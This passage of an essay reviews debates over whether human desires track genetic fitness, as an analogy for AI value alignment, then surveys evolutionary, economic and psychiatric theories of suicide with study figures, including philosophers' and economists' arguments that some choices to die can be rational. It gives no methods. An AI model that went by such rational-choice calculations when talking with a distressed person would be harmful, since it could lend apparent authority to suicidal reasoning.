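Imagined choices are fairly weak evidence, since people might refuse strange surgery simply because they distrust the surgeon. But adoption is a real case in which parents love children who are not genetically related to them, and few would trade such a child for a cousin's child just to have one who shares more of their genes. Soares's examples concern what people value for its own sake, and he seems clearly right about that. He regards this as the uncontroversial part of his argument, and separates it from the more disputed claim that an AI that valued goodness only as much as humans value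 fitness would create a bad future.

Eliezer Yudkowsky agrees with Soares, and he points out in *Thou Art Godshatter* that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century. People also have no instinctive revulsion at condoms. Biology students now learn the concept of inclusive fitness every year, and hardly any of them adopt it as a goal, so lacking the concept doesn't fully explain why people don't pursue it.

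*Deprecated*, a rebuttal of Soares, counts even a mediocre attempt that relies on proxies as maximising fitness, much as critics of the adaptation-executer slogan do. But a woman doing her best to have children and gain status might act nothing like she would if she were doing her best to maximise her fitness.

### Contraception and the older ways of limiting families

Yudkowsky has also argued that the link between human desires and fitness broke suddenly and late, when technologies such as contraception arrived in one burst. Kaj Sotala disputes this history in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. He argues that a desire for sex was never enough to produce descendants, because a baby needs years of care and parents who didn't want it could let it die. He quotes an anthropology book reporting that the Ache, a foraging people in Paraguay, killed about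 a fifth of their children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, researchers recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births.

Foragers had reasons to want few children, since a mother could hardly carry more than one on the move and children contributed little food until well into their teens. Farmers could put children to work and had larger families. Sotala concludes that selection gave people separate desires to have sex, to have children and to look after them, along with many desires unrelated to children, and a way of weighing these desires that depends on circumstances. Modern people still have the same desires but weigh them differently. He cites a 2022 study in which 78% of those polled had or wanted children.

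This is good evidence against the claim that condoms alone separated desire from fitness. It is weaker evidence that the two have not separated at all. A forager who gave up one baby may have saved an older child, and so ended up with more surviving children than if she had tried to raise both. A couple in Seoul who stop at one child seldom have to choose between one child's survival and another's. They could weigh their desires exactly as their ancestors did, and the results would still be much worse for their fitness.

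Sotala accepts most of this in an exchange below his essay. He agrees that a desire can persist after its effects on fitness have changed, and that its original purpose will not correct it. He rejects only the stronger claim that human behaviour has become completely disconnected from what selection favoured. His critic replies that the argument needs only the weaker claim. By then, they disagree less about human beings than about how much the human example should worry people who build AI.

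### Is fitness what selection aims at?

Sotala's title refers to a separate argument, which he illustrates with a breeder who likes light-coloured moths. The breeder starts with 100 moths and lets all the light ones breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each moth that breeds contributes 100 sperm or eggs, copies of the gene for lightness multiply 45-fold, and copies of the gene for darkness multiply 32.5-fold. These numbers are the genes' fitnesses. The breeder was selecting for light moths, and it would be odd to say he was selecting for fitness, which only measures how strongly he favoured one colour over the other.

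Sotala thinks that what natural selection favours changes with the environment. When soot blackened English cities, birds ate the light moths and dark ones became common. When the air cleared, the light ones came back. Biologists used the word "fitness" in both cases, though selection favoured opposite colours. He infers that we should expect evolved minds to pursue the particular things that selection favoured wanting, such as the survival of their children, rather than fitness itself. People generally do pursue those things.

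His critic in the comments replied that the causes run in opposite directions in the two cases. The breeder first picks a colour, and his choice determines which moths are fit. In the sooty city, the colour of the walls determines which moths survive, and their survival determines which colour becomes common. In both cases, moths that survive and breed better become more common, which seems a better general description of natural selection than a list of colours. But the critic also agrees that humans still have, to a first approximation, the drives that selection gave them, so both descriptions lead to the same prediction about human psychology.

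### Success by numbers

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell judges by the outcome instead of the psychology. He thinks critics who point to condoms are objecting to a detail of the design when only the score matters, which he takes to be something like the number of copies of the genes that define a species. If a typical great ape species scores 1, he puts humans above 10,000. The UN (2024) counted 8.2 billion people in 2024 and expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a lower and earlier peak of about nine billion around 2056, which would still be exceptionally high for a large mammal.

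Cannell adds that if intelligence tended to turn animals away from reproduction, we should find ruins left by intelligent species that stopped breeding, but nobody has found any. He also suggests that some people, such as the old nobility with their concern for bloodlines, consciously want descendants. If other drives failed too often to lead to reproduction, genes that produced this desire would become more common.

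The missing ruins are weak evidence, because humans are the only known species that could have left any, and the period of very low fertility has barely begun. The population figures are reliable, but they don't measure what anyone wanted. The population grew so much largely because farming and medicine kept people alive, and people had plenty of reasons to want food and health without caring how many human genomes existed. At most, Cannell's figures show that, until recently, humans on the whole behaved as if they wanted their species to multiply.

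Another difficulty is that selection within a population doesn't favour larger populations. One commenter on Cannell's essay imagines a gene A that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than their neighbours, while every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene A will spread to every member of the species even if this makes the species dwindle. A gene B with the opposite effects will disappear, even though it would make the species more numerous.

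Sotala's essay contains a plant example of gene A. Some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die, so the trunks spread. Eventually every plant is a tree, shading other trees and spending energy on wood that could have gone into fruit, and the average plant has fewer offspring than when they were all bushes.

Another commenter objects that, if relative frequency were the measure, a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would count as a perfect success as long as all ten survivors carried it. That is an odd notion of success, but selection within a species would still favor such a gene, because it acts on a gene's share of the population, not on the population's size. Cannell answers the example of gene A by saying that selection also acts between groups and between species. His critics accept this but hold that much more selection happens within species.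 If they are right, human desires evolved mainly because they helped some people leave more descendants than others, and a large human population doesn't show whether they still do.

### One couple on three measures

Much of the disagreement disappears when everyone judges the same people, such as a couple who have two healthy children, use contraception for twenty years, and have no more because they want to keep their jobs and give each child a bedroom.

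A parent who carries one copy of a gene passes it to each child with a probability of one half, so if the parent has two children, they carry one copy between them on average, and the number of copies stays the same. Whether the gene becomes more common depends on how many children other people have. If we ignore child deaths and the age at which people have children, the gene's frequency is multiplied each generation by roughly two divided by the average number of children.

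| Measure | Compared with | Result for the couple |
|---|---|---|
| Number of humans | A typical great ape species | They belong to an enormous success |
| Number of humans | Replacement, about 2.1 children where few die young | Slightly too few |
| Gene frequency | World average, 2.19 | Their share falls by about 9% |
| Gene frequency | South Korean average, 0.82 | Their share more than doubles |
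| Gene frequency | Average in sub-Saharan Africa, 4.29 | Their share falls by more than half |
| Gene frequency | The six children they might have had | A third of what was possible |
| Intention | Their wish for children | Fulfilled |
| Intention | A wish for fitness | They never had one |

Cannell's argument depends on comparing humans with other apes. Sotala can point out that a couple with two children wanted children and had them. Soares asks whether fitness was ever the couple's goal, and it wasn't. The commenters who called modern humans a failure of alignment were judging people by how many children they could have had. By that standard, people with two children do badly almost everywhere, even in South Korea, where two is well above average.

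The couple probably won't have more descendants by having fewer children and investing more in each. For two children to produce as many grandchildren as four, each would need to have twice as many children as they would have had in the larger family, and modern incomes don't seem to raise fertility by nearly that much. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that many early attempts to explain low fertility involved asking whether it might increase the number of descendants in the long run. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares evolutionary explanations, including one in which parents have fewer children because labour markets reward costly skills. Even under that explanation, low fertility is not adaptive.

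### The menu and the choice

Fitness is a much better predictor of which things humans are capable of wanting. A biologist who knew how our ancestors lived could have predicted that people would want food, sex, safety, children and the respect of their neighbours. Sotala makes the same point about computer games, which no ancestor had. People play them to pass the time, enjoy a story, socialise or feel competent, and hunter-gatherers presumably wanted all of those too. Some of this is hindsight, since we already knew what people like, and a love of art would have been hard to predict. Still, the list is short compared with everything a mind could want, which includes goals no child grows up with, such as an overriding desire to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

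It is far harder to predict from fitness what people will choose than what they will desire. South Korea's fertility rate fell from 2.56 children per woman in 1980 to 0.82 in 2021. Genes can hardly have changed in forty years, so Koreans in 2021 had much the same inherited desires as their parents. Someone reasoning from fitness would have expected fertility to hold steady or rise as the country grew so rich. A better forecast would have needed facts about housing, schooling, careers and what other couples were doing.

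A large fall in births may not require a large change in what people want. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick point out that children come in whole numbers, so if couples become slightly less keen on a second child, many who were close to undecided will stop at one. They argue that very little is needed to move a generation from 1.8 children per woman to 1.3, a fall of more than a quarter. Most people in that generation could still be fond of children, and many would have at least one.

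## Self-destruction that natural selection can favour

People who choose to have small families still want to live, so survival might seem to be the one desire that fitness reliably predicts. But an animal's death sometimes leaves more copies of its genes than its continued life would have done. William Hamilton's condition for when selection favours such a sacrifice, known as Hamilton's rule, is

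*rb* > *c*.

Here *c* is the number of offspring the animal loses through the act, *b* is the number of extra offspring its relatives have as a result, and *r* is their relatedness to the animal, which is one half for full siblings.

Suppose a sick animal can expect 0.2 more offspring if it lives. If it dies, the food it would have eaten allows its full siblings to have 0.6 more offspring between them. Then *rb* is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is greater than 0.2, so its death satisfies the rule.

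Counting genes gives the same answer. If a rare gene makes its carriers give up their lives in this situation, each of the animal's own offspring would have inherited it with probability one half, so the death removes 0.1 copies on average. Each sibling carries the gene with probability one half and passes it to half of its offspring, so the siblings' extra offspring carry 0.15 copies on average. Because this gain exceeds the loss, the gene spreads even though it kills some of its carriers.

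The result depends on the numbers. If the beneficiaries were cousins, *rb* would be only 0.075, and selection would favour staying alive. It would also do so if the animal could expect 0.4 more offspring instead of 0.2. The gene must also act only in the right circumstances, because if it killed the healthy siblings too, none would be left to pass it on. Such selection should therefore produce animals that protect their lives in most situations and sacrifice them in a few.

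### Insects and cells

A sterile worker insect has no offspring to lose, so *c* is close to zero and almost any benefit to her relatives satisfies the rule. *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Suicide* (Aubin, Berlin and Kornreich, 2013) describes three circumstances in which social insects die for the nest. Some, like the honeybee, die while fighting an enemy. Others die to prevent an attack. In one Brazilian ant species, a few workers stay outside at dusk to hide the nest entrance, and they seldom survive the night. In some species, sick workers leave the nest, which makes them less likely to infect the others. *Choosing Death Over Survival* (Chatterjee and Rai, 2021) mentions an apparent case among leaf-cutting ants that carry a parasite.

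*Testing the bargaining vs. inclusive fitness models of suicidal behavior* (Syme, Garfield and Hagen, 2015) cites an experiment on *E. coli* bacteria that similarly destroy themselves when a virus infects them. Their deaths make the virus less likely to reach related bacteria, and the behaviour can evolve even when relatedness is fairly low.

Cells in an animal's body routinely die by a built-in process called programmed cell death. A human embryo's hands start out paddle-shaped, and the fingers separate when the cells between them die. In the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, 131 of the 1,090 body cells that form during development die this way. The cells of a body are almost genetically identical, so their relatedness, *r*, is close to 1, and only eggs and sperm contribute to the next generation. A skin cell that dies for the good of the body therefore loses almost nothing in Hamilton's terms.

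Cancer can result if cells don't die when they should. Tumour cells out-reproduce their neighbours, so selection within the body favours them. But their descendants nearly always die with the body, and selection among animals favours those whose damaged cells destroy themselves.

### Being a burden to relatives

Human suicide differs from the self-sacrifice of sterile insect workers, because most humans can reproduce and most people who die by suicide are not defending anyone. In *Human suicide* (1980), the psychologist Denys deCatanzaro argued that suicide acts against fitness more directly than any other maladaptive behaviour. He proposed several explanations, including that suicide may occasionally benefit surviving relatives who share the person's genes.

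He later expressed this idea as a formula. As Aubin and colleagues describe it, the formula adds a person's own expected reproduction to the effects that their staying alive has on the reproduction of each relative, weighted by relatedness. In symbols,

*V* = *ρ* + Σ *r*ₖ*e*ₖ,

where *ρ* is the number of further offspring the person can expect, and *e*ₖ is the change in relative *k*'s expected offspring if the person stays alive. This change is positive for a grandmother who feeds her grandchildren and negative for someone who uses up food that relatives need. For the sick animal, *V* = 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the formula is Hamilton's rule rearranged.

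DeCatanzaro (1991) argued that this quantity, *V*, should predict how strongly an individual tries to preserve itself. In a solitary species, *V* can fall to zero but no lower, and at zero selection favours neither survival nor death. In a highly social species, *V* can be negative when an individual with poor prospects of reproducing is also a burden to relatives. People would only need to inherit a tendency for their will to live to weaken in those circumstances; they wouldn't have to calculate *V*.

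The hypothesis predicts that suicidal thoughts will be most common where both conditions are present, and some surveys support this. For *Empirical Support for an Evolutionary Model of Self-Destructive Motivation*, Brown, Brown and colleagues surveyed university students aged 18 to 24. Students who felt they were a burden to their families were more likely to think about suicide, and the link was stronger among those who had poor health, unsatisfying romantic relationships or mothers who were young. These effects were independent of depression and hopelessness. The result for students with young mothers is the most distinctive, because a young mother can still have more children, so a burden on her reduces fitness more.

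But the students reported how much of a burden they felt, while the hypothesis depends on whether people in their position really were a burden in the past. Aubin and colleagues point out that depression makes people pay more attention to negative information, which probably leads them to overestimate how much they burden others.

Syme and colleagues tested the hypothesis on anthropologists' accounts of suicide in 53 societies. They found 474 relevant passages, about half describing particular cases and half describing a society's general views. Two of the researchers recorded whether each passage supported various predictions. The table gives the share of societies in which at least one passage reported each circumstance or outcome.

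| Circumstance or outcome | Share of societies |
|---|---|
| A threat to the person's prospects, such as losing a partner | 88.7% |
| Powerlessness to improve the situation | 84.9% |
| Conflict with others | 77.4% |
| The person was a burden | 30.2% |
| Others were worse off afterwards | 39.6% |
| Others were better off afterwards | 5.7% |

Evidence that a death had harmed other people was therefore about seven times as widespread as evidence that it had helped them. The passages also described people with good reproductive prospects more often than people with poor ones (25.9% against 15.2%), the opposite of what deCatanzaro's hypothesis predicts. Support for the hypothesis was stronger for older people and in societies at high latitudes. Aubin and colleagues mention accounts of old or very ill Inuit people who died during famines, typically at their own request. Syme and colleagues conclude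 that the hypothesis describes a real but uncommon pattern.

They also ask why a person who burdened relatives would not leave them instead. If leaving relieved the family just as much and preserved even a small chance of having children, it would be better for the person's genes than dying. Relatives could also stop helping. DeCatanzaro's hypothesis therefore works only if death has some advantage over separation, and it is hard to see what that would usually be. Even if death once had an advantage, Aubin and colleagues argue that welfare systems in modern Western societies share the cost of caring for people, so practically no genes benefit from such deaths.

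### Signals of need

Most suicide attempts are not fatal. Syme and colleagues report 10 to 100 or more attempts for every death among young adults in the United States. The *bargaining model*, which the anthropologist Edward Hagen first developed to explain depression, therefore treats attempts as the behaviour that selection may have favoured and deaths as a by-product.

The model relies on costly signals, such as the begging of baby birds. A chick that calls loudly may attract a predator. Suppose calling carries a 5% risk of death and always brings food. A starving chick has a 20% chance of surviving without extra food and a 60% chance with it, so calling raises its chance to 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%. A well-fed chick has an 80% chance without extra food and an 82% chance with it, so calling lowers its chance to 0.95 × 0.82, or about 78%. Only the starving chick gains by calling, so the parents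 can trust that a chick that calls is hungry.

*Depression and suicidality as evolved credible signals of need in social conflicts* (Gaffney, Adams and colleagues, 2022) applies this reasoning to people who need help from those they are in conflict with. If a daughter says that an arranged marriage will make her miserable, her parents may suspect her of exaggerating to get her way. Crying is easy to fake, so it may not convince them. Behaviour that puts her future at risk is harder to fake, because someone with good prospects has more to lose. She doesn't need to plan any of this, because the model is about how her emotional responses might have evolved.

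The bargaining model predicts that suicidal behaviour will mostly follow conflicts that a person cannot resolve alone, that it will be most common among the young and healthy, and that other people will respond by helping. The anthropological records fit the first two predictions fairly well. The third has less support. Of the 84 passages about survivors, 30 mentioned some benefit to them, though many anthropologists did not record what happened next. About 81% of all passages supported at least one element of the bargaining model, but comparing this figure with the one for deCatanzaro's model favours the bargaining model, because the researchers looked for about twice as many of its elements. The researchers, who included Hagen, also knew the hypotheses when they classified the passages.

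Gaffney, Hagen and colleagues tested the third prediction in an experiment. They gave 1,240 people in the United States and India a story about someone who asks for help but has a motive to lie. In one story, a girl who has disrupted her parent's earlier relationships accuses the new partner of assaulting her, and there is no evidence either way. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they believed her and how likely they were to help. They then read that she had either repeated her request, cried, shown mild or more severe depression, or attempted suicide, and rated both again.

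The more harmful a behaviour was to the person doing it, the more others believed that person and were willing to help. Compared with a repeated request, a suicide attempt raised belief by 21 points and willingness to help by 27. Signs of psychiatric distress alone did not seem to explain the effect, because in a pilot study people were much less inclined to believe or help a woman with symptoms of schizophrenia.

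The experiment shows how readers respond to a story, which may differ from how exhausted or hostile relatives behave. It also leaves open whether the behaviour evolved to produce that response. People help someone with a broken leg, but that doesn't mean legs evolved to break in order to attract help. An attempt may convince others simply because it is evidence of suffering, whatever caused it.

The supposed gamble is also a very bad one for many people. Syme and colleagues cite a study in which the risk of suicide in the year after an episode of self-harm was 66 times that of the general population. They take this to suggest that many deaths are accidental results of self-harm. Chatterjee and Rai object that past self-harm predicts later suicide, whereas unemployment, disability and substance abuse predict accidental death after self-harm. If many of the people who die intended to, their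 deaths are harder to describe as accidents of bargaining.

Another objection is that the factors these theories emphasise rarely appeared in notes by people who had attempted or died by suicide, as Lester found in *Three evolutionary theories of suicide and their irrelevance for individual suicides*. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because neither deCatanzaro's hypothesis nor the bargaining model claims that people are aware of the evolutionary reasons for what they do. A more serious problem is that the most common findings in the anthropological records, conflict and powerlessness, also cause great pain, so the records would look much the same if people sometimes try to die to escape pain.

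### Deaths that benefit a parasite

An animal's self-destructive behaviour sometimes benefits genes that are not its own. *Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that can infect any mammal but completes its life cycle only in cats. Aubin and colleagues describe experiments in which healthy rats avoided the smell of cats while infected rats were attracted to it. Drugs against the parasite prevented the change. A rat that approaches cats is likely to die without leaving more offspring, but the parasite gets into a cat. Some worms also make the insects they infect jump into water, where the worms continue their life cycle.

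Aubin and colleagues suggest that *Toxoplasma* might affect humans in a related way. Our ancestors were prey for leopards and other big cats, so a parasite that made them reckless might have reached its final host more often. If they are right, infected people should show more suicidal behaviour, and several studies that Aubin and colleagues cite have found this. Other studies link the infection to traffic accidents and schizophrenia.

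These are correlations, and some other difference between infected and uninfected people could explain them. Even if the infection does raise the risk of suicide, the parasite need not have evolved to do this in humans. It spends much of its life in rodents, and a change that makes a rat approach a cat might have unrelated effects in a human brain. Suicide also doesn't usually bring people close to leopards. Aubin and colleagues call the idea speculative and accept that almost no parasite genes could benefit from such an effect today.

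### Pain and foresight

Nicholas Humphrey, a psychologist, and C. A. Soper, a psychotherapist, think most suicide benefits no genes and is a by-product of two capacities that are useful separately, one of which is pain. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Depression From an Evolutionary Perspective* (Hollon, Andrews and Thomson, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers put squid in a tank with a hungry sea bass. Injured squid that had received an anaesthetic during surgery were slower to evade the bass than injured squid that had not, and the bass ate more of them.

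The other capacity is understanding that death ends all experience. In *The lure of death*, Humphrey (2018) claims that no other animal understands this. In his essay *Why Do So Many People Want to Die?* (Sapiens, republished from Aeon), he supposes that people first grasped it about 100,000 years ago. Anyone in severe pain could then think of death as an escape. He calls suicide to escape pain "a sure path to genetic extinction" and argues that many of the young people who die this way would probably have recovered and lived successful lives.

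Selection could favour both capacities despite this danger, provided that they prevented more deaths than they caused. The explanation also fits the ages at which suicide occurs. Suicide is rare before adolescence, which is when most people develop the necessary understanding. It also occurs among healthy young people whose relatives badly miss them, and deCatanzaro's hypothesis has trouble explaining these cases.

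Swanepoel and Soper (2025), in *Mental disorders may prevent, not cause, suicide*, ask why suicide is not far more common, since nearly everyone suffers and nearly every adult can think of death as a way out. They argue that people who lacked protection against the thought left fewer descendants, so selection gradually equipped humans with defences. Some defences keep most people fairly cheerful and hopeful most of the time. Others make it harder to plan or to act when pain lasts. They interpret some symptoms of mental illness as such defences.

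Humphrey also expects defences against suicide, but Soper notes that he expects them to be mainly cultural, such as religious prohibitions. In a 2017 talk, *The Lure of Death*, Humphrey described humans as having no natural immunity to the idea of suicide. Both accounts imply that intelligence does not by itself make a creature want to live. On Humphrey's account, evolution left intelligent people exposed to a danger that their societies had to manage, while on Soper's, human intelligence needed special protection before it was safe to have.

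Much of this is hard to test. Humphrey concedes that archaeologists cannot expect fossil evidence of how common suicide was in prehistory. Soper's defences are also easy to fit to any outcome. If someone who can barely get out of bed survives a suicidal crisis, one can say the lethargy may have protected them, and if they die, one can say the defence failed.

Swanepoel and Soper reply that their theory predicts that suicidal thoughts will often appear early in a mental disorder, before the symptoms that supposedly hold them back. It also predicts that chronic physical pain will increase the risk of both suicidal thoughts and mental disorder. The prediction about timing is more useful, because many theories would predict that chronic pain makes people miserable. A stronger test would compare people in equal pain and ask whether those with the supposedly protective symptoms were less likely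 to die. That comparison would be difficult because nobody can measure another person's pain precisely.

### What selection preserves

Hollon and colleagues say that evolution selects for the fittest gene line, not necessarily the fittest individual. In most animals the difference seldom matters, because an animal's genes usually do best if the animal stays alive. It matters a great deal for a worker ant or a skin cell, whose genes reach later generations through others. Copies of an AI model could similarly be expendable parts of a lineage.

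Humans are much closer to the first case. For most of their lives they can have children or help relatives who can, so *V* is normally positive, and selection should have given them a strong general desire to live. The worldwide suicide rate, which Chatterjee and Rai give as 10.6 per 100,000 people per year, fits this. But the same theory predicts that an embryonic cell between two fingers will have no such desire. To know whether an evolved thing will try to preserve itself, a biologist has to know how its genes get into the next generation and whether its survival helps.

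## Human suicide as pathology or as rational choice

Most people who die by suicide are not protecting relatives, as a honeybee does when it stings, so explaining their deaths requires looking at how they came to act. Either the person's mind was not working properly, or the person considered the future they expected and preferred death.

If a suicide is a choice, then reasons can outweigh even the wish to live. A suicide caused by a malfunction of the mind would show very little about what a well-working mind would choose. Some suicides may be choices and others malfunctions, and a single death can involve both an illness and a reason.

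### The economists' model

The best-known rational-choice account comes from Hamermesh and Soss (1974), in *An Economic Theory of Suicide*. They treated the decision much as economists treat saving for retirement. A person looks ahead, estimates how good each remaining year will be, and adds up the estimates. In yearly steps, the total is

*Z* = Σ *β*ᵗ *P*ₜ *U*(*C*ₜ − *K*ₜ),

where *t* counts the years from now and *P*ₜ is the chance of still being alive in year *t*. The discount factor *β* is slightly below 1, so later years count for less. *C*ₜ is what the person will consume that year, *K*ₜ is the cost of merely staying alive, and *U* turns the difference into utility. Being dead has a utility of zero. Each person also has a taste for living, *b*, and the model predicts suicide when *Z* + *b* falls below zero.

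A thought experiment suggests that *b* stands for something real. Burri (2019), in *The Option Value of Life*, describes a choice between dying painlessly tonight and living seven more years that would make one's life as a whole neither better nor worse. Most of the people she has asked strongly prefer the seven years. The philosopher Frances Kamm thinks this preference can be reasonable. Burri thinks it rests on a mistake. In her view, people are perhaps applying the rule of thumb that longer lives are usually better, combined with an ingrained tendency to avoid death that may have spread because it helped people survive. If she is right about that tendency, *b* is partly a result of natural selection, while *Z* depends on what the person expects.

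Because *b* can take any value, no single death could contradict the model. Researchers can test it only on groups, by checking whether suicide is more common where *Z* should be lower. According to *The Economics of Suicide Revisited*, Hamermesh and Soss predicted that suicide rates would rise as lifetime income fell and, under certain conditions, as people aged, and found support for both.

The prediction about age is less certain than it sounds, because having fewer years left to add up brings *Z* closer to zero whether those years will be good or bad. Rates should rise with age mainly if the years get worse, as they might when illnesses accumulate. Case and Deaton (2017) checked both predictions against American records in *Suicide, Age, and Well-Being*. They used education as a rough guide to a person's prospects because death certificates give education but not income.

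| US suicides per 100,000 people, 2013 | Ages 25–34 | Ages 35–54 | Ages 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 6.1 | 8.7 | 6.3 |
| All men | 23.4 | 27.0 | 30.4 |
| Men without a high school diploma | 26.4 | 26.0 | 26.5 |
| Men with a high school diploma only | 29.3 | 32.1 | 32.5 |
| Men with a four-year degree | 10.0 | 17.0 | 23.8 |

Men's suicide rates rose with age, as the economic model predicts, but women's peaked in middle age, and rates among black Americans of both sexes fell with age. Smith (2019), in *It is Time to Kill the Economic Theory of Suicide*, calls the prediction about age wrong and the whole model fundamentally flawed. He is right about age if the prediction is meant to hold for everyone. His verdict on the whole model goes further than this evidence supports, because a version that assumes different prospects for different groups could fit the figures, though it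 would predict much less.

Education predicts suicide somewhat better. Young men with a degree had about a third of the suicide rate of young men who had only finished high school. But men who hadn't finished high school had lower rates than men who had, despite having worse prospects and reporting less satisfaction and more pain.

If people compare the value of living with the value of dying, places where life seems better should have fewer suicides. Case and Deaton used a survey that asked Americans to rate their lives from 0 to 10. Among non-Hispanic whites, the correlation between states' average ratings and suicide rates was 0.16, which is weak and positive when it should be negative. Even the share of people who gave their lives the lowest ratings was unrelated to the suicide rate. Physical pain was more strongly correlated with suicide rates, at 0.39.

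The days of the week provide a more direct test. People's lifetime prospects are not much worse on Monday than on Saturday, and their ratings of their lives were the same every day. But from 2008 to 2013, about 950 more men died by suicide on Mondays than on Saturdays each year, against a baseline of roughly 4,000 for each day of the week. Women and people well past retirement showed the same pattern. Moods and pain did vary over the week. More deaths were associated with a rise in pain since the day before, more than with the level of pain, although Case and Deaton had only seven data points for this comparison, one for each day.

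Some researchers conclude from the variation in suicides by weekday that many suicides have a large impulsive component. Someone could still reach a settled decision over months and then act on a bad day, in which case the weekday would explain only the timing. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the view that only changes in lifetime prospects matter.

### What waiting is worth

The model also gives a standard for judging a decision, whether or not people live up to it. Suppose a person's life is worth −1 a year at present, and each year brings a 20% chance of a lasting recovery, after which every year is worth +1. With a discount factor of 0.95, a recovered life is worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² and so on, which comes to 20. To keep the sum simple, ignore death from other causes. The value *V* of staying alive while still miserable then satisfies

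*V* = −1 + 0.95 × (0.2 × 20 + 0.8*V*),

so *V* is about +11.7. A person who assumed that the misery would never end would get −20 from the same present. Present misery alone therefore doesn't make ending life rational, even for someone who cares only about their own future utility. In this example, a chance of recovery of 6% a year would be enough to make *V* positive.

The figure of 11.7 is an ordinary expected value, which Hamermesh and Soss's rule already takes into account. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck identified another reason to wait, which the rule leaves out. They studied investments that a firm can postpone but cannot undo, such as building a factory. If the firm will soon know more about demand, keeping the choice open has its own value, called *option value*, and the firm may do best to wait even when building now looks profitable. They suggested in passing that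 the same is true of suicide, which is also irreversible.

Burri gives the example of a patient who has just learned she has a progressive, incurable disease. There is a 90% chance that she will suffer badly and a 10% chance that her symptoms will stay mild. Her life as a whole would be worth 500 if it ended now, 400 if she suffered badly and 600 if her symptoms stayed mild. The expected value of living on is 0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 600 = 420, which is less than 500, so Hamermesh and Soss's rule counts against living on.

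But the patient will find out which course her disease is taking, and she can reconsider then, for example by declining life-prolonging treatment. If she can do this as soon as she knows, the worst result is still about 500 and the best is 600. The expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 600 = 510, minus whatever she suffers in the meantime. Waiting is therefore better if that suffering amounts to less than 10.

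The figure of 400 no longer affects the result. In Burri's model, the severity of the bad outcome makes no difference, because the patient doesn't have to accept it in advance. The result depends on how good the good outcome would be, how likely it is, and how hard the wait will be. The argument works only if she will learn something while she waits and can act on it. It doesn't change the figure of 11.7 above, because in that example the person learns nothing new about the chance of recovery from another year of misery.

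Dixit and Pindyck think that many people who end their lives "project the bleak present into an equally bleak future". If so, these people fail the economists' own test of rationality, because they overlook the chance of recovery and the value of waiting to see. Dixit and Pindyck suggest that religious and social taboos may usefully compensate for this error. Burri objects that taboos apply equally to people who have not made the error, and can prolong their suffering. She would rather relieve the distress of people who feel suicidal and help them see why their situation may be less dire than it seems.

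### Philosophers who defend some choices to die

Burri accepts that choosing to die can be rational when suffering is severe and the chance of substantial improvement is slim. Others reached similar conclusions without using economics. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that age, sickness or misfortune can make life worse than not existing. In the 1970s, Richard Brandt compared the decision to a choice between possible futures, and held that some people, such as those with a painful terminal illness, could rationally choose the shorter one. He also warned that depression distorts the comparison, since a person in despair tends to overlook some good possibilities and underestimate the likelihood of others. He advised putting off the decision until the depression had lifted.

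Some philosophers reply that nobody can rationally prefer death, because nobody can examine being dead and compare it with being alive. Burri's figures avoid this difficulty because they compare a whole life that ends now with one that ends later, and assign no value to being dead.

Terminal illness is the clearest case, partly because it removes most of the uncertainty that makes waiting valuable. Oregon has allowed doctors to help some terminally ill adults to die since 1997. The patient must be expected to die within six months and must normally ask more than once. A doctor who suspects that a psychiatric disorder is impairing the patient's judgement must refer the patient for counselling. About a third of approved patients never use the assistance. Some die of their illness first, but others seem to value having the choice and keep deciding to live a little longer, as one would expect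 from the option-value argument. Oregon law does not classify these deaths as suicides, and they differ in most respects from the deaths that researchers usually study.

### Diagnoses made after death

The main evidence for pathology comes from *psychological autopsies*, in which researchers interview relatives and friends of someone who died by suicide, read any medical records, and decide whether the person had a mental disorder. *Risk factors for suicide in adults* (Favril, Yu and colleagues, 2022) combined 37 such studies from 23 countries, covering 5,633 suicides and 7,101 comparison cases. Of the people who died by suicide, 71.1% had a mental disorder at the time of death, compared with 22.2% of the comparison group. The odds of suicide were about 13 times as high for people with a disorder as for people without one, and for depression alone they were 11 times as high.

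Estimates of the share of suicides with a psychiatric diagnosis vary widely. *Psychiatric diagnoses in 3275 suicides*, a 2004 review, put it at 87.3%. *Psychiatric morbidity and suicidal behaviour in low- and middle-income countries* found a pooled share of 58% in the better studies from China, India and Indonesia, with single studies ranging from 30% to 80%. The difference may be real, or it may reflect differences in what relatives notice and report in each country.

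Critics object that these diagnoses are made after the death, by people who know it was a suicide. A sister trying to understand her brother's death may remember a quiet month as a depressed one. Suicidal thoughts are also a standard symptom of depression, so the suicide can count towards the diagnosis used to explain it. Favril and colleagues found a weaker association between suicide and mental disorder in studies that compared suicides with other deaths, mostly accidental or sudden ones. These studies may give the fairer comparison because the relatives in both groups were bereaved, although people who die in accidents may also have higher than average rates of mental disorder.

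The opposite error, a missed disorder, is also possible. The 2004 review suggests that this happened with some of the people without a diagnosis, since an informant may know little about someone's last weeks. *Psychosocial and psychiatric factors preceding death by suicide* cites another review in which 37.1% of cases had no apparent disorder, and mentions underdiagnosis as one possible reason. Underdiagnosis plausibly explains some of those cases, but if every missing diagnosis counts as an oversight, no result could show that a person without a disorder had died by suicide.

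Even an accurate diagnosis would not explain why some people with a disorder die by suicide and most do not. If the shares that Favril and colleagues found held worldwide, a global suicide rate of 10.6 per 100,000 would mean roughly 34 deaths a year per 100,000 people with a disorder and 4 per 100,000 people without one. The difference is large, but only about one in 3,000 people with a disorder would die by suicide in any year. In the same studies, unemployment also raised the odds of suicide 3.8-fold, physical illness 2.9-fold, and conflict with a partner 5-fold.

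A person with a psychiatric diagnosis may still have reasons for wanting to die. A man with both depression and advanced cancer may want to die because of the cancer, and he may be able to describe his prospects accurately. A doctor who considered only his depression would miss this. Whether the depression explains his wish depends on whether it distorts his judgement, since he could decide carefully and still be wrong about his prospects.

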